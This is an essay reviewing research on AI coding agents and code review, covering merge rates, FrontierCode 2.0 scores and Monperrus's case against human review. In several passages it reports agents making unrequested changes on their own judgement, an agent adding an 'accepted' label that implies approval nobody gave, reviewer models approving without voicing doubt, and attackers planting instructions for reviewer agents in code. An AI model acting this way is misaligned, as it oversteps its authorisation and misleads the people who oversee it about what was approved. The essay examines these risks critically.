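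There is little evidence on how often teams later reverse agents' changes. The closest figures in *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) come from studies it cites. In one, 22.7% of the issues agents had introduced, as detected by *static analysis* (software that looks for likely faults without running the code), were still in the latest version of the repositories. Developers may have fixed the others or deleted the code that contained them. In another, more than half of the references from one agent pull request to an earlier one were for corrections. Neither figure measures how often changes were reversed, so a merge rate of 84% could be followed by a lot of repair or very little.

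### Cursor's effect on speed and complexity

Some damage builds up too slowly to notice when reviewing a single pull request. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, with similar projects that didn't. The adopters produced code considerably faster for a while, but the complexity of their code increased and stayed higher after the speed gain faded.

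Complex code takes longer to understand and change, so an early gain in speed can cost a project time later.

In this study, developers used Cursor as an assistant and did not leave it to work unattended. A developer who watches the code appear can reject a clumsy solution immediately, but nobody is watching when an agent works overnight. However, today's models are much better than the ones these projects used. The study is a good reason to track complexity in repositories that agents maintain, but it can't be used to predict how much complexity those agents will add.

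### FrontierCode 2.0: would a maintainer merge it?

A change can pass its tests and still not be good enough to merge. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, studied agents' changes that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real GitHub issues. The changes dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and maintainers would have refused to merge roughly half of them. The agents couldn't revise their work after feedback, as a human contributor would, so the result is better evidence of the weakness of passing tests as a standard than of a fixed limit on what agents can do.

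*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presented FrontierCode in June as a benchmark intended to measure directly whether a maintainer would merge a change. Cognition, the company behind Devin, published it and released a harder version on 27 October, described in *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026). For the harder version, more than 20 open-source developers built tasks from repositories they maintain and spent over 40 hours on each task. They wrote criteria for correct behaviour, sensible design and fit with the existing code. A solution that fails any *blocking* criterion scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets.

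| Model | Score on 2.0 | Score on 1.1 | Fall, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 49.1% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

The top score comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and the others from Cognition. A score of 49.1% means that at least 49.1% of attempts passed the blocking criteria, and probably more, because a solution that passes them can still lose points on the other criteria. A maintainer wouldn't necessarily merge 49.1% of the changes. Models that were within a few points on the earlier version are now far apart, so a team that chose an agent based on the old scores may want to reconsider.

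The new version of FrontierCode puts more weight on thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that a good engineer would infer without being told. If the prompt describes a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a neighbouring part, a thorough agent fixes both. Most people who ask for a fix want this, but a thorough agent that has misread a chat makes a larger unwanted change. FrontierCode can't measure that risk because every task starts with a prompt that somebody wrote.

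### The case for ending human review

Monperrus (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review* that agents should take over routine code inspection from people. Monperrus claims that agents can serve every established purpose of review: finding defects, enforcing conventions, spreading knowledge and keeping the team aware of changes. An agent can read the whole file, its tests and its history at any hour. It can also fix a fault itself instead of leaving a comment and waiting.

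Monperrus considers the common compromise, in which agents write code and people review it, a dead end. People approve plausible code because checking it properly takes too much effort, so their review offers false assurance. Agents keep producing more code, and the review queue grows. Developers at large organisations already spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review. As agents get better at finding faults, fewer remain that only a person would catch, but the person's time costs just as much.

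Monperrus proposes that an independent agent check each change and call in a person when the agent is unsure or the change exceeds a set level of risk. People would also continue to handle novel architectural decisions and regulated code for which a named person must be accountable.

Monperrus's paper is a synthesis with no new experiment, and its evidence is weaker than its conclusion. Much of that evidence is agents' rising scores on SWE-bench, which went from under 2% to over 70% in about two years. Those scores measure how well agents write fixes that pass tests, not how well they review code, and the maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about half of such fixes. Monperrus supports the claim that people rubber-stamp agents' code with a 2015 paper that predates agents' pull requests by years. The very fast merges of 2025 fit the claim, but the later rise in human review that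 Agarwal and colleagues found is hard to reconcile with it.

Monperrus also considers several objections, including that a model may approve a change without mentioning that it is unsure, that it may share blind spots with the model that wrote the code, and that an attacker can plant instructions for it in the code. To reduce missed defects, Monperrus proposes requiring several agents to agree, which works well if they make different mistakes. If each of three reviewers misses 10% of defects independently, only 0.1% get past all three, but if they all miss the same defects, 10% still get through. Models from different companies would probably share fewer blind spots, but their mistakes can't be assumed to be independent. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work, and Srinivasan and colleagues found in experiments that adding agents as reviewers didn't reliably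 make a team's work safer.

### What people miss, and how little time they have

Monperrus has better evidence for the weaknesses of human reviewers. The paper cites studies of Microsoft in which reviewers seldom caught deep faults in a program's logic. Most of their comments were about style, small improvements and what the author intended.

Reviewers also have more to read. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Agentic Much?* that 22% to 29% of 128,018 GitHub projects had adopted coding agents by February 2026. Commits (saved sets of changes) made with an agent's help were larger than those people wrote alone. Larger pull requests are harder to check. They were also less likely to be merged for every agent in one analysis cited in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*.

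Agents could do much of the review work without fully replacing people. If an agent finds a missing test or a careless error before a person starts reading, that person has more time for the harder questions. But a person who sees a clean report from the agent may skip those questions too.

Agarwal and colleagues analysed 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads about code review, and concluded that whether AI's effect on software is good or bad depends on the reviewers' expertise and how the team organises review, not on the AI. This theory is built from opinions, some of them from vendors, and still needs testing. But it fits Russo's finding that much depends on the repository, and it would explain why experienced developers can disagree sharply about review while each describes their own team accurately.

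### Working code and authorised changes

Monperrus's list of purposes does not include checking whether the team had decided to make the change. This check matters a great deal when an agent acts on unreviewed discussion. Suppose an agent reads a remark that the export's time limit is too short and raises the limit from 30 seconds to two minutes. The code is tidy, the tests pass, and a reviewer successfully exports a large file. The reviewer can fairly conclude that the change works, but may not know that the team kept the limit low to protect a database that other services share.

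Reading the code more carefully wouldn't help unless someone had recorded that reason there. The reviewer has to find out who decided to raise the limit and whether that person had the authority to do so. Human reviewers already ask about intent, and a question like "Why are we doing this?" can reveal that nobody asked for the change. An agent could ask the same question or search for a recorded decision, but it can't find a decision that the team never wrote down.

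Monperrus would leave to people changes that depend on "requirements that no agent has been given access to". This exception could cover much of the work in a chat channel. The proposal makes most sense where developers specify each task in advance, as Holloran does with many of his issues, because an agent reviewer can then compare the change with an approved request.

Merge statistics can't separate whether a change was authorised from whether it was well reviewed. If an owner asks an agent for a fix and merges it two minutes later, the change is authorised but has barely been reviewed. Suppose instead that Claude starts a fix unprompted, and a colleague spends an hour checking the code, assuming that someone else requested it. Nobody authorised that change, but it would look safer than the first on measures such as review time.

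Reviewers stop some unwanted changes, but this takes effort. In *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, fixes for irrelevant tasks drew a median of three comments before rejection, compared with two for merged fixes. Unwanted changes that get merged are harder to count because nothing marks them as mistakes.

A reviewer with authority over the product can authorise a change by merging it, if they know that nobody has approved it yet. An agent that starts work on its own judgement should therefore say so plainly in the pull request. Otherwise, a reviewer may take the pull request's existence as a sign that someone wanted the change.

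Even a label that appears to record approval can mislead. The kubestellar workflow that Khelifi and colleagues reproduce runs when someone assigns Copilot to an issue already labelled as a request for an AI fix. An agent then adds the label "triage/accepted", which the workflow defines to mean that the issue is accepted for work. Somebody chose to assign Copilot, but the new label doesn't record a second decision by a maintainer, so it doesn't prove to a reviewer that the project agreed to the work.
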